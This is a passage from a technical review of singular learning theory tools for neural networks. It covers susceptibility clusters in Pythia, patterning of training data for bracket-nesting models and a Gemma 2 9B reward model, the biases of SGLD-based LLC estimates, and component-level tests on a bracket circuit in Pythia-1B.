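Wang and Murfet later tested this by editing the training data. They shortened runs of spaces to a single space and trained a new model, and the fin dispersed. They then replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar fin for brackets appeared in the new model's map. These results show that the maps change with the training data as expected, but they don't identify a counting mechanism. Wang and Murfet drew the bracket map from the edited text, which contains many long runs of brackets. A map of the original model on the same text would show how much of the new fin was due to training.

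### Clusters in Pythia

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M and computed vectors for 780,000 tokens in context. They first removed the dominant direction in which all the heads move together. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, instead of relying on a map.

They found 510 interpretable clusters. One contains words that begin a sentence, such as "Finally" and "Thus", and another contains opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. Many clusters contain only one token, so the shared label may produce the similarity, as it does in the loss kernel. But context also matters, because asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis, and decimal points are separate from full stops that end sentences.

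Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using the work of Chen and Murfet, who treat the probabilities of each next token in each context as a large matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns called modes. Up to a constant, a token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, with weights that depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights and therefore similar vectors. Tokens can also have similar vectors because the model has not learned to distinguish them. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because the true probabilities are unknown, so the theory can be used to explain the clusters but not to test them directly.

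Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal activations into many rarely active parts. Half of the clusters matched a feature found in Pythia-70M. The researchers also measured the same groups of tokens in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion weights, and found that the groups persisted. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one method or one model. However, neither check involved changing the model to test whether the tokens in a cluster depend on a shared mechanism. Text is itself highly structured, so any measurement that distinguishes brackets from word endings will produce some tidy clusters.

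### Predicting the effect of retraining

A stronger test is to predict what will happen when the training data change, and then retrain. Wang and Murfet do this with a method they call patterning. Suppose $\chi$ is a table of susceptibilities with one row per measured quantity and one column per input. If $dh$ lists small changes in how much each input counts, the quantities change by

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

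up to a factor of $n\beta$. Patterning runs this backwards. One picks the desired change $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$. Many solutions usually exist, and a standard tool called the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares.

They first targeted the induction circuit. They scored tokens along the direction that separates this circuit from the other heads, then trained new models in which the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit had zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, with four models at each setting. Almost no induction heads formed at a weight of zero. They formed sooner at higher weights, and models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in ordinary models.

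The susceptibilities therefore picked out tokens that drive the formation of the circuit. But researchers already knew that repeated sequences drive it, and a simple rule that finds repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well. The rule would also have needed much less compute than the susceptibilities, which took about 500 times as much as training the model.

The second experiment is more informative, because the right data were not obvious beforehand. Small transformers were trained to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

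In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner choosing between two solutions with equal loss prefers the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings and compared the three models that nested best with the three that relied most on counting. Two types of string stood out:

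- "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end;
- "almost equal" strings, in which the two counts differ by two and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding more of them doesn't provide evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet predicted that almost-nested strings would push training towards counting, and almost-equal strings towards nesting. They trained 100 models on each dataset and measured how often the models correctly rejected the strings left out of training.

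| Training data | Mean accuracy on the strings left out |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and with the almost-nested strings all 100 models learned to count. The results fit the complexity explanation less well. On the data with more almost-nested strings, the estimated LLC rose for nesting models and barely changed for counting models, as predicted. The almost-equal strings should have raised the LLC of counting models, but the LLC fell for all models, and most for those that nested. Nesting still became simpler relative to counting, though not in the way predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a linear prediction. The experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities can be used to find influential examples, and weaker evidence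 that this works because they track the LLC.

### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers in training. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one. They often come to favour long or heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on about 75,000 such pairs, then tried to reduce this bias by changing how much each pair counted.

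Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured the bias towards style with RM-Bench, a set of questions with right and wrong answers in several styles. In its Easy split the right answer has the richer style, in Normal the styles match, and in Hard the wrong answer has the richer style. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard. They computed how the loss on each split would respond to each training pair, solved for weights for the training pairs that would raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and trained the model again. In a second version, they set separate targets for five kinds of question in each split, which made 15 losses in all. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

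| Weights on the training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The weights from three losses cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. The model therefore relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

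RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer rather than refuse. These weights reduced accuracy on the Easy version of these questions from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal, because patterning had given these pairs very low weights. When they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the improvement on Hard remained. This confirmed that the low weights on these pairs had caused most of the drop.

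The weights computed on Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights seem to capture something about the data that models in the same family share.

This is the largest test of patterning, but it doesn't test measuring individual components, because the quantities are losses of the whole model on chosen questions and the sampler varies all the weights together. The results support using covariances to find influential training pairs, but they don't show which part of the reward model contains the bias.

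### The choice of quantity and simpler alternatives

Susceptibilities depend heavily on the quantity one chooses to measure. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, for example, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles and measured how its loss responded to data with stronger collisions. When they varied only the attention heads, the susceptibility changed sign just as the model learned to handle collisions, but it stayed flat when they varied the whole network.

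Hitchcock and colleagues answer that researchers need not choose the right property of the data the first time. Sampling takes most of the compute, and one run can be used for many properties, so trying several adds little. This helps when researchers know roughly what they are looking for. It also makes them more likely to find a pattern by luck, so it becomes more important to test the pattern by retraining.

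Hitchcock and colleagues tested whether simpler scores might select the same data, using a transformer with 15 million weights that learned to generate grids of filled and empty cells. Every grid had to contain a connected path of filled cells from bottom to top. The susceptibility of the loss on cells that had to be filled to complete the path suggested that sparser grids would teach the rule faster, and retraining confirmed this. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly. The dot product between two gradients, which requires no sampling, showed some of the same structure.

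Wang, Donoway and Murfet compared their weights with weights based only on the difference in length between the two answers. In a single run, the length-based weights raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. This rules out the simplest explanation, that patterning only penalises length. However, they matched the strength of the length-based weights to patterning instead of tuning it, and weaker weights might do better. Another method, which suppresses formatting features inside the model and needs no retraining, gained 13.2 points on Hard with a different reward model. Patterning gained 14.2 points, but computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

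The reward model experiment did not compare patterning with weights based on gradients, which would be the most useful test. The sampling used $n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$, so the loss outweighs the pull toward the trained weights only in directions where the loss has curvature above about 167. If most directions are flatter than that, the susceptibilities will be close to dot products of gradients. Kreer and colleagues found that such products predicted the results of retraining better than sampled covariances did in one small language model. Until someone runs the comparison on the reward model, we can't tell how much the sampling contributed.

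### What the theory guarantees

The definition of a susceptibility uses the population loss, but in practice the sampler only has the loss on a finite training set. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the usual estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true susceptibility as the amount of data grows, and that its average error also goes to zero. The result requires $n\beta$ to go to infinity while $\beta$ goes to zero, and it covers singular models, for which the standard proofs fail.

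Patterning needs more than this, because it inverts the table of susceptibilities. Inversion can magnify small errors, and Elliott and Murfet warn that a good estimate of the table may give a poor estimate of its pseudo-inverse. Adding a small constant before inverting restores the guarantee for the modified inverse, but the reward-model experiment used the plain version. The experiment also changed the data far more than a linear theory allows. About 5% of the weights from three losses were negative, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet handled these by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They say the success of such large changes is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theory.

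The theorem is also about exact averages over the local posterior for the training set. SGLD only approximates these averages, and with a fixed step size its estimates have a bias that more samples do not remove.

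## How reliable the estimates are

We can measure SGLD's errors only in networks whose LLC has been calculated another way, and deep linear networks are the largest such family. Apart from the sampler's errors, an estimate also depends on the settings $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, on whether training had reached a minimum, and on noise in the recorded losses.

### Checks against exact values

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights and compared their estimates with a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. They tuned the sampler once for each size class. The largest networks needed steps 25 times smaller than the smallest networks, and chains five times as long. The estimates were close to the formula's values at every size, whether sampling began at a perfect solution or at one that training had found. Some chains broke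 down numerically and are missing from the results.

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions of a network, and a randomly chosen solution may have a higher one. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose individual LLCs they could calculate. Their "special" solutions have the lowest possible LLC and sit where many families of solutions cross. Their "generic" solutions are usually less degenerate. Calculating the LLC of generic solutions soon takes too much computation as networks grow, so they tested these only in networks with at most about 10,000 weights, while they tested special solutions in networks with up to 100 million.

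One study compared SGLD with four other samplers. At special solutions in networks of about 10 million weights, every sampler's average estimate was accurate at some step size, but many SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where SGLD's average was accurate. Two variants, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Both adapt each weight's steps to its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients can move further.

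In the small networks, where both types of solution were available, SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at generic solutions but underestimated it at special ones. Larger steps did not correct this and made more chains fail. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. The error therefore depends on the solution's degeneracy, which is what the LLC is supposed to measure.

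RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ranked pairs of large networks correctly by LLC even at step sizes too small to give the right values. This was a fairly easy test, though. Networks in the 10-million class had between 2 and 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so their LLCs must have differed a great deal. The LLCs of two attention heads, or of two stages of one training run, may differ by only a few per cent.

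Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions, but in general half that number is only an upper bound on the LLC. For example, the loss $w^4$ has one such direction, so the bound is $1/2$, but its LLC is $1/4$. Deep linear networks have no degeneracy like that of $w^4$, so accurate estimates on them do not guarantee accurate estimates on a transformer.

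No exact LLC values are available for a transformer, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could only test whether estimates were consistent. They tracked the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer language model through training, and found that RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no number, which made the failure obvious, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. Wang and colleagues used SGLD for their head-by-head curves, so those curves may be unreliable, although they looked similar across four training runs.

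### Why one step size does not suit every direction

A single weight with loss $\tfrac12 cw^2$ shows where the sampling error comes from. With $\gamma = 0$, each SGLD step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta n\beta c/2$ and adds noise of variance $\eta$. The spread of $w$ settles where the shrinking and the noise balance, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1/2}{1 - \eta n\beta c/4}$$

The exact answer is $1/2$. If $\eta n\beta c$ is 0.2, the formula gives 0.526. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, simulated this case and measured 0.5275. If $\eta n\beta c$ is 2, the estimate is 1, twice the exact answer, and at 4 the chain diverges.

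The steepest directions therefore limit the step size, and the flattest ones then take very long to explore. A direction needs about $1/(\eta n\beta c)$ steps to reach its full spread. That is 5 steps when $\eta n\beta c$ is 0.2, but 5 million for a direction a million times flatter. After 50,000 steps, the flat direction has reached only about 1% of its final variance. (A pull towards the trained weights shortens the wait, at the price of changing the answer.)

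A single sampling chain can overstate the contribution of steep directions and understate that of flat ones. These errors may cancel in the total, so the LLC estimate for the whole network can be correct even when the contributions of individual directions are wrong.

### How the settings change the number

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early and learns the general rule much later. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition, then repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained model, changing only $\gamma$ and the step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relationship with $\gamma$ at each step size tried.

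The earlier formula for quadratic losses suggests how such a pattern can arise, since it counts only the directions whose curvature is well above $\gamma/n\beta$. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions with curvatures between 0.001 and 0.01, another 1,000 between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on. Every tenfold increase in $\gamma$ then lowers the estimate by about 500. The estimate levels off only if there is a gap between the curvatures of the directions that matter and those of the directions that do not. Once $\gamma/n\beta$ is much larger than every curvature, the estimate falls in proportion to $1/\gamma$.

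Cullen and colleagues conclude that researchers must keep the settings constant to compare estimates, and that comparing an estimate with a theoretical value is difficult. They had derived a theoretical LLC for their networks, about 80,900 for one with 1,024 hidden units that adds modulo 53. They did not test this number, but they did test the prediction that the LLC increases linearly with the number of hidden units and with the modulus. The estimates matched this prediction, although their absolute values had no fixed meaning.

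The length of the chain also matters. The standard settings in that study were $\gamma = 5$, a step size of $10^{-4}$ and chains of 700 steps, with the first 100 discarded. Under the usual SGLD update, a chain with these settings needs about 2,000 steps to spread out along a direction in which the loss is flat, so a longer chain would probably have given different estimates for the same network.

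Even a perfect sampler would underestimate the LLC at a finite $n\beta$ where valleys of solutions cross. For the loss $a^2b^2$, whose LLC is $1/2$, Cai calculates a value of 0.43 at $n\beta = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. The shortfall is roughly $(m-1)/\log(n\beta)$, where $m$ is the multiplicity, so it shrinks very slowly as $n\beta$ grows. To correct for it, Cullen and colleagues describe estimating the LLC at several values of $n\beta$ and extrapolating.

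In practice, researchers choose the settings largely by looking at the average loss along the chain. Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until this curve is truly flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is far too low. For the step size they borrow a check from a related sampler, which rejects steps with a large numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still calculate the probability that the other sampler would have accepted it, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (They advise a larger step when the average is too low. This must be a slip, since larger steps cause the error.)

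These checks catch chains that have clearly failed, but a chain can pass them and still be unreliable. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests, AdamSGLD's loss curves looked normal even when the step size was too large. A loss curve can also be flat when the chain has barely moved along some directions. In a network with thousands of directions, each of these changes the average loss by only a tiny fraction, although the result for a single input may depend entirely on one of them.

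### Sampling on a slope

A loss with a slope and no curvature shows how unfinished training can produce a negative estimate. Let $L(w) = L(w^*) + g^\top x$, where $g$ is the gradient at the saved weights and $x = w - w^*$. Following Cai, write $t$ for $n\beta$ and $h$ for the radius that the pull allows, so that $h^2 = 1/\gamma$. The local posterior is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(-t\,g^\top x - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

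Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with mean $-th^2g$ and variance $h^2$ in every direction. The samples therefore sit downhill of the saved weights, and their average loss is lower by $th^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. Multiplying by $t$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\lambda = -t^2h^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

With $n\beta = 100$, $\gamma = 1$ and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is $-100$.

Real losses have both slope and curvature. When the pull is strong, the estimate is approximately

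$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{th^2}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,H - 2t\lVert g\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all the curvatures. The estimate is negative if $2t\lVert g\rVert^2$ is larger than this sum. Strengthening the pull further shrinks both terms equally, so it brings a negative estimate closer to zero but can't make it positive. It also means that a stable, positive estimate at high $\gamma$ may still contain a large negative contribution from the slope.

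Cai measured the effect in five small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the average estimate after 1, 40 and 100 epochs (passes through the training data). All three rows use the same chains at each epoch and differ only in the loss Cai subtracted.

| Loss subtracted | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the saved weights (the usual choice) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
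| Lowest loss in the same chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss in the chain from epoch 100 | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

When the usual loss was subtracted, the average estimate was negative for the first eight epochs and then rose, but with either alternative it fell. Whether the networks seemed to become more complex during training therefore depended on which loss was subtracted.

Toru Imai proposed an estimator in 2019 that does not subtract anything:

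$$\hat\lambda_V = t^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left[L_n(w)\right]$$

Under the volume law, the variance of the rise in loss is about $\lambda/t^2$, so multiplying the variance by $t^2$ gives approximately $\lambda$. The estimate $\hat\lambda_V$ is $(n\beta)^2$ times the average entry of the loss kernel table.

Imai's estimator can't be negative, but it is just as wrong on a slope. In the linear example, the variance of the loss is $h^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the estimate is $+t^2h^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, or $+100$ with the numbers above. It makes sense to calculate both estimates from the same chain, because they should roughly agree at a minimum of the loss if the loss outweighs the pull, but have opposite signs on a pure slope.

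### Noise in the recorded losses

Each loss along the chain is usually measured on a minibatch, which adds noise because some minibatches are harder than others. In the usual estimator, this noise averages out over the chain. But the loss at the saved weights enters the estimate only once, so its error does not average out. At $n\beta = 8{,}700$, an error of 0.01 in that loss shifts the estimate by 87. The loss at the saved weights is therefore worth calculating on the full dataset, as Lau and colleagues do.

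Noise in the recorded losses biases Imai's estimator upward, and recording more losses doesn't remove the bias. The variance of the recorded losses is the variance of the true losses plus the average variance of the noise, and the estimator multiplies both by $t^2$. Cai measured the effect on the loss $w^2$, whose LLC is $1/2$. Each recorded loss was the average of 64 readings, and the noise in each reading had a standard deviation of only 0.002. At $t = n\beta = 10{,}000$ the noise still added 6.25, and the estimate was 6.83. Subtracting the lowest recorded loss from the mean gave a worse estimate, 11.0, because the lowest of many noisy losses lies well below the true minimum.

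Cai's correction takes several readings at the same weights. The weights have not moved between these readings, so any difference between them must be noise. The procedure has four steps:

1. At each sampled weight setting, calculate the loss on $N$ fresh minibatches that play no part in the sampler's own updates.
2. Average the $N$ losses, and record how much they vary among themselves.
3. Calculate the variance of the averages along the chain.
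4. Subtract the part that the noise contributes, which is the average variance among the readings divided by $N$, and multiply by $t^2$.

Cai proves that the result is correct on average for any given chain. In the example, the method reduced 6.83 to 0.58, compared with the 0.55 that the finite step size alone would give.

In the MNIST networks, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance estimate at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. This happened in all five networks, and the corrected curves reached their lowest points between epochs 37 and 49. Someone using the uncorrected curve to look for stages of training would have missed this change from falling to rising.

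The turn may still have nothing to do with complexity. Cai varied the radius $h$ over an eightfold range and found the late rise in 19 of 20 cases, but in only 3 after removing the part of the loss that a straight slope would explain. The share of noise also depended on the radius, ranging from 62.5% to 88.2% at epoch 40. All the networks had the same small architecture. Each recorded loss used 512 minibatches of 64 images, more than half the size of MNIST's training set, so the full loss would have taken less than twice as much computation. The correction will be more useful on datasets where calculating the full loss is impractical.

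The sampler's own errors also remain. Minibatches add noise to the gradients, which can spread the samples too widely. Lau and colleagues found SGLD as accurate as a sampler with exact gradients on a small ReLU network, but the noise may matter more in larger models.

### What the errors do to a single score

The average score over many inputs can be accurate even when the individual scores are not. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 inputs is $b^2/2$, where $b$ is a weight that affects only that input, and a chain provides the equivalent of 100 independent samples. Each per-sample LLC then has a typical sampling error of 14%. Because these errors are independent, they largely cancel in the average over all the inputs, which is off by less than half a per cent. Close agreement between several chains on the total LLC is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are reliable.

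The problem is worse in a table of correlations. With 100 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses is typically off by about 0.1. A table for 10,000 inputs contains about 50 million pairs, so hundreds of unrelated pairs would have a correlation above 0.4 by chance. A search for each input's nearest neighbours picks out these pairs. Repeating the search with a second chain would expose most of these false matches.

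Errors that multiply every score by the same factor, or add the same amount to each, don't change the ranking. The factor $n\beta$ in front of the per-sample LLC is an example. But $\gamma$ is different because it affects some directions more than others. Suppose that in the network with 99 common inputs and one rare input, the common inputs' loss is ten times as steep, $5a^2$ instead of $a^2/2$. The rare input still has loss $b^2/2$, and $n\beta$ is 100.

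| $\gamma$ | Score of a common input | Score of the rare input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

The rare input scores 50 times as high as a common one when the pull $\gamma$ is weak, but only a ninth as high when it is strong. Comparing two chains run at the same $\gamma$ can't reveal this reversal, since both would give the same ranking.

A slope also affects inputs differently. In the linear case, the score of an input with gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ is

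$$\hat\lambda(x) = -t^2h^2\,\nabla\ell(x)^\top g$$

Suppose half the inputs have gradient 0.3 and the other half $-0.1$, so the average is 0.1. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 100$, the two groups score $-3$ and $+1$, and the average score is $-1$. An input therefore gets a high score if further training would raise its loss, even if the computation behind it is simple. Covariances are more reliable here, because a constant gradient moves the centre of the samples but not their spread.

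Minibatch noise is the only error that is smaller for single inputs. The loss on one input at given weights can be computed exactly, without a minibatch, unless the network itself behaves randomly. Loss traces and loss kernels therefore don't need Cai's correction, though noisy gradients still affect the weights at which the losses are recorded. A susceptibility also involves the average loss. If that average comes from independent minibatches, its noise makes the susceptibility less precise but doesn't bias it.

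Scores for components have a different weakness, because each component needs its own chain. If all the chains use the same step size, the estimate may be too high for a component with steep directions and too low for a flat component, whose chain may not have finished spreading out. The ranking would often still be correct, but the differences between components would look larger than they are.

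### Which comparisons are safe

Lau and colleagues made a fairly safe comparison with ResNet18 by varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum one at a time and keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on test images, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. The absolute values mean little, but the trend was the same in each set.

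The table applies the same reasoning to the comparisons that researchers make most often.

| Comparison | How far to trust it |
|---|---|
| Two inputs recorded in one chain | Large differences are reliable at that $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ if a second chain agrees |
| Two components of one model, with the same data and settings | Fairly reliable if several step sizes give the same order |
| Two checkpoints of one training run, with the same settings | Reliable late in training; early on, the slope may dominate |
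| Models of different sizes | Broad trends only, since larger models often need smaller steps |
| Scores from separate studies | Not comparable unless all the settings match |
| An estimate and a theoretical value | Tested mainly in deep linear networks |

Even the safest of these comparisons relies on the sampling chain staying at weights that give much the same predictions as the trained model. Keeping it there is a separate problem in large language models.

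### Objections to the theory

Some critics doubt that singular learning theory explains much about neural networks, even if the estimates are accurate. One popular argument is that networks learn simple functions because learning favours solutions with a low LLC. Joar Skalse's post *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) called this a tautology, because a low LLC means that the architecture makes a solution easy to reach. The argument then amounts to saying that networks favour solutions they can easily reach, which doesn't explain why those solutions are simple in any ordinary sense.

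Lau and colleagues accept Skalse's objection and reply that the LLC does not measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs a task, as their example of the random lookup table illustrates. The objection has little effect on comparisons within one network. It matters more if someone concludes from a high score that the network is doing something complicated in the everyday sense.

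Another objection is that the theorems describe Bayesian learners, while real networks learn by gradient descent. Cullen and colleagues reply that gradient descent with small batches behaves approximately like a sampler, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. This fits the ResNet18 results, and in their own experiments higher learning rates also coincided with lower peak LLCs and a shorter delay before the network generalized. But the approximation requires gradient noise to be about equally strong in every direction. They don't claim to derive the path of training from the theory, and they say a complete connection between the two is still missing.

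The sampler also lacks a theoretical guarantee. The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly as the weights get larger. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the assumption fails for two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland show this and say that explaining why samplers still produce good estimates is an open problem. The support for the method in these networks comes from its results on cases with known answers.

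Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the LLC estimate resembles an older measure of flatness, the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise, which is roughly proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC estimate and the trace in 100 training runs. The two rose and fell together until the networks had generalized, after which the LLC estimate kept falling while the trace began to rise. They therefore measure different things at $n\beta = 30$ and a pull of $\gamma = 5$. With pulls in the tens of thousands, as in some of the loss-kernel and patterning experiments, most of this difference would disappear wherever the pull outweighs the curvature.

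## Tests against known circuits and in large language models

Wang and colleagues compared their estimates for each attention head with what that head does, but only in a transformer with 3 million weights. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published the first such comparison in a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B. They found a circuit by intervening on the network, without measuring its loss landscape, and then tested whether the landscape around each component reflected that component's role.

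### A circuit for closing brackets

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from training, so Ji and colleagues could follow every component over time.

They generated strings of nested brackets of four types and looked at the positions where the next token closes a bracket. The correct token is the partner of the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list that grows with each opening bracket and loses its last entry with each closing one. The algorithm specifies what a network has to track at every position, so the researchers knew what to look for inside it. The model is only moderately accurate, at 59.5%. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When it had to choose among the four closing brackets, it was right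 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, they set the output of each component to zero in turn. They then restored components to an ablated network until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. Further tests assigned roles to 26 components. Some encode the current token or update the stack, and others read off which type of bracket to close and turn that into a prediction.

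The evidence for this circuit is strong. Ji and colleagues identified directions in the network's activations that represent the stack. Removing them from the components that write to the stack cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%. The account is incomplete, because a network restricted to the identified directions kept only 76% of its preference for the correct bracket.

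### How far SGLD moves the weights

The estimator of Lau and colleagues assumes that SGLD samples weights close to the trained ones. Ji and colleagues tested this assumption for five components and for the whole model, at four checkpoints. They used $\gamma = 100$, $n\beta = 636$ and 160 steps, in line with the standard software. The weights typically moved by about three times the typical size of a weight in the same matrix with a step size of $10^{-5}$, and by about seven times that size with a step size of $10^{-4}$. Every chain ended at weights that gave clearly different predictions.

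Most of this movement was noise. Over 160 steps of size $10^{-5}$, the noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{160 \times 10^{-5}} = 0.04$. The loss gradient was less than 1% as large as the noise at each step, but it pushed consistently in one direction, which in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. The average loss fell below the loss at the trained weights, so at the smaller step size the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with a median of $-172$.

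Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint with a much weaker pull and $n\beta = 1.77$. When they sampled all the weights of the final model this way, its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Giving all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a loss of 10.83, so the sampled networks retained almost nothing the model had learned.

These chains still produced an orderly LLC curve. A ruined network's loss is about equally high at every checkpoint, so subtracting the trained network's loss from it gives roughly the training loss curve upside down. Across the 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of $-0.99$ with the model's original loss. Much of this correlation came from early training, and the relationship was considerably weaker after step 2,000. An LLC that rises smoothly as a model improves therefore does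 not by itself show that the model is becoming more complex.

A stronger pull kept the weights in place, but Ji and colleagues needed a $\gamma$ of about 700,000 to limit the movement to about 5% of a typical weight. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on the samples, which are just Gaussian noise from the prior, centred on the trained weights.

### Sampling inside a safe region

Ji and colleagues therefore excluded samples outside a safe region, where the model's predictions differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, its loss by at most 0.1 and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. They perturbed one component at a time, scaling the perturbations to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, and reweighted the samples to match the local posterior. They used the KL version of the behavioural loss so that sampling started at an exact minimum.

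Wherever the reweighting was reliable, the estimate was almost exactly

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\,A, \qquad A = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

where $F$ is the component's Fisher information and $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is the sum of its curvatures. Ji and colleagues call $A$ the Fisher trace. This is the earlier formula for quadratic losses in the case where the pull outweighs every curvature.

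At larger values of $n\beta/\gamma$, the formula counts directions instead of adding up their curvatures. Reweighting no longer works there, so the researchers measured the distribution of each component's curvatures and put it into the formula. The next table applies the median results for the final checkpoint to a head with a typical Fisher trace of 0.05. Because the weights are scaled, these ratios aren't comparable with those in earlier experiments.

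| $n\beta/\gamma$ | Share of the value $(n\beta/\gamma)A$ | Approximate estimate for the head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 2,150 |

Ji and colleagues found no gap in the curvatures where the estimate could level off. The count of constrained directions was still growing about fourfold with every tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ at the bottom of the table, and it grew faster beyond that. A head in Pythia-1B therefore has no definite number of constrained directions at these resolutions, although its exact LLC is fixed.

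### Agreement at the end of training

For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues used a sampler that rejects some of its steps so that the samples follow the intended distribution. They set $n\beta/\gamma$ to 10 and compared each component's estimate with how much ablating it changed the predictions. Components with higher estimates tended to matter more for closing brackets, with a rank correlation of 0.64 over all 144 components, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. But the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so sampling added practically nothing to the ranking.

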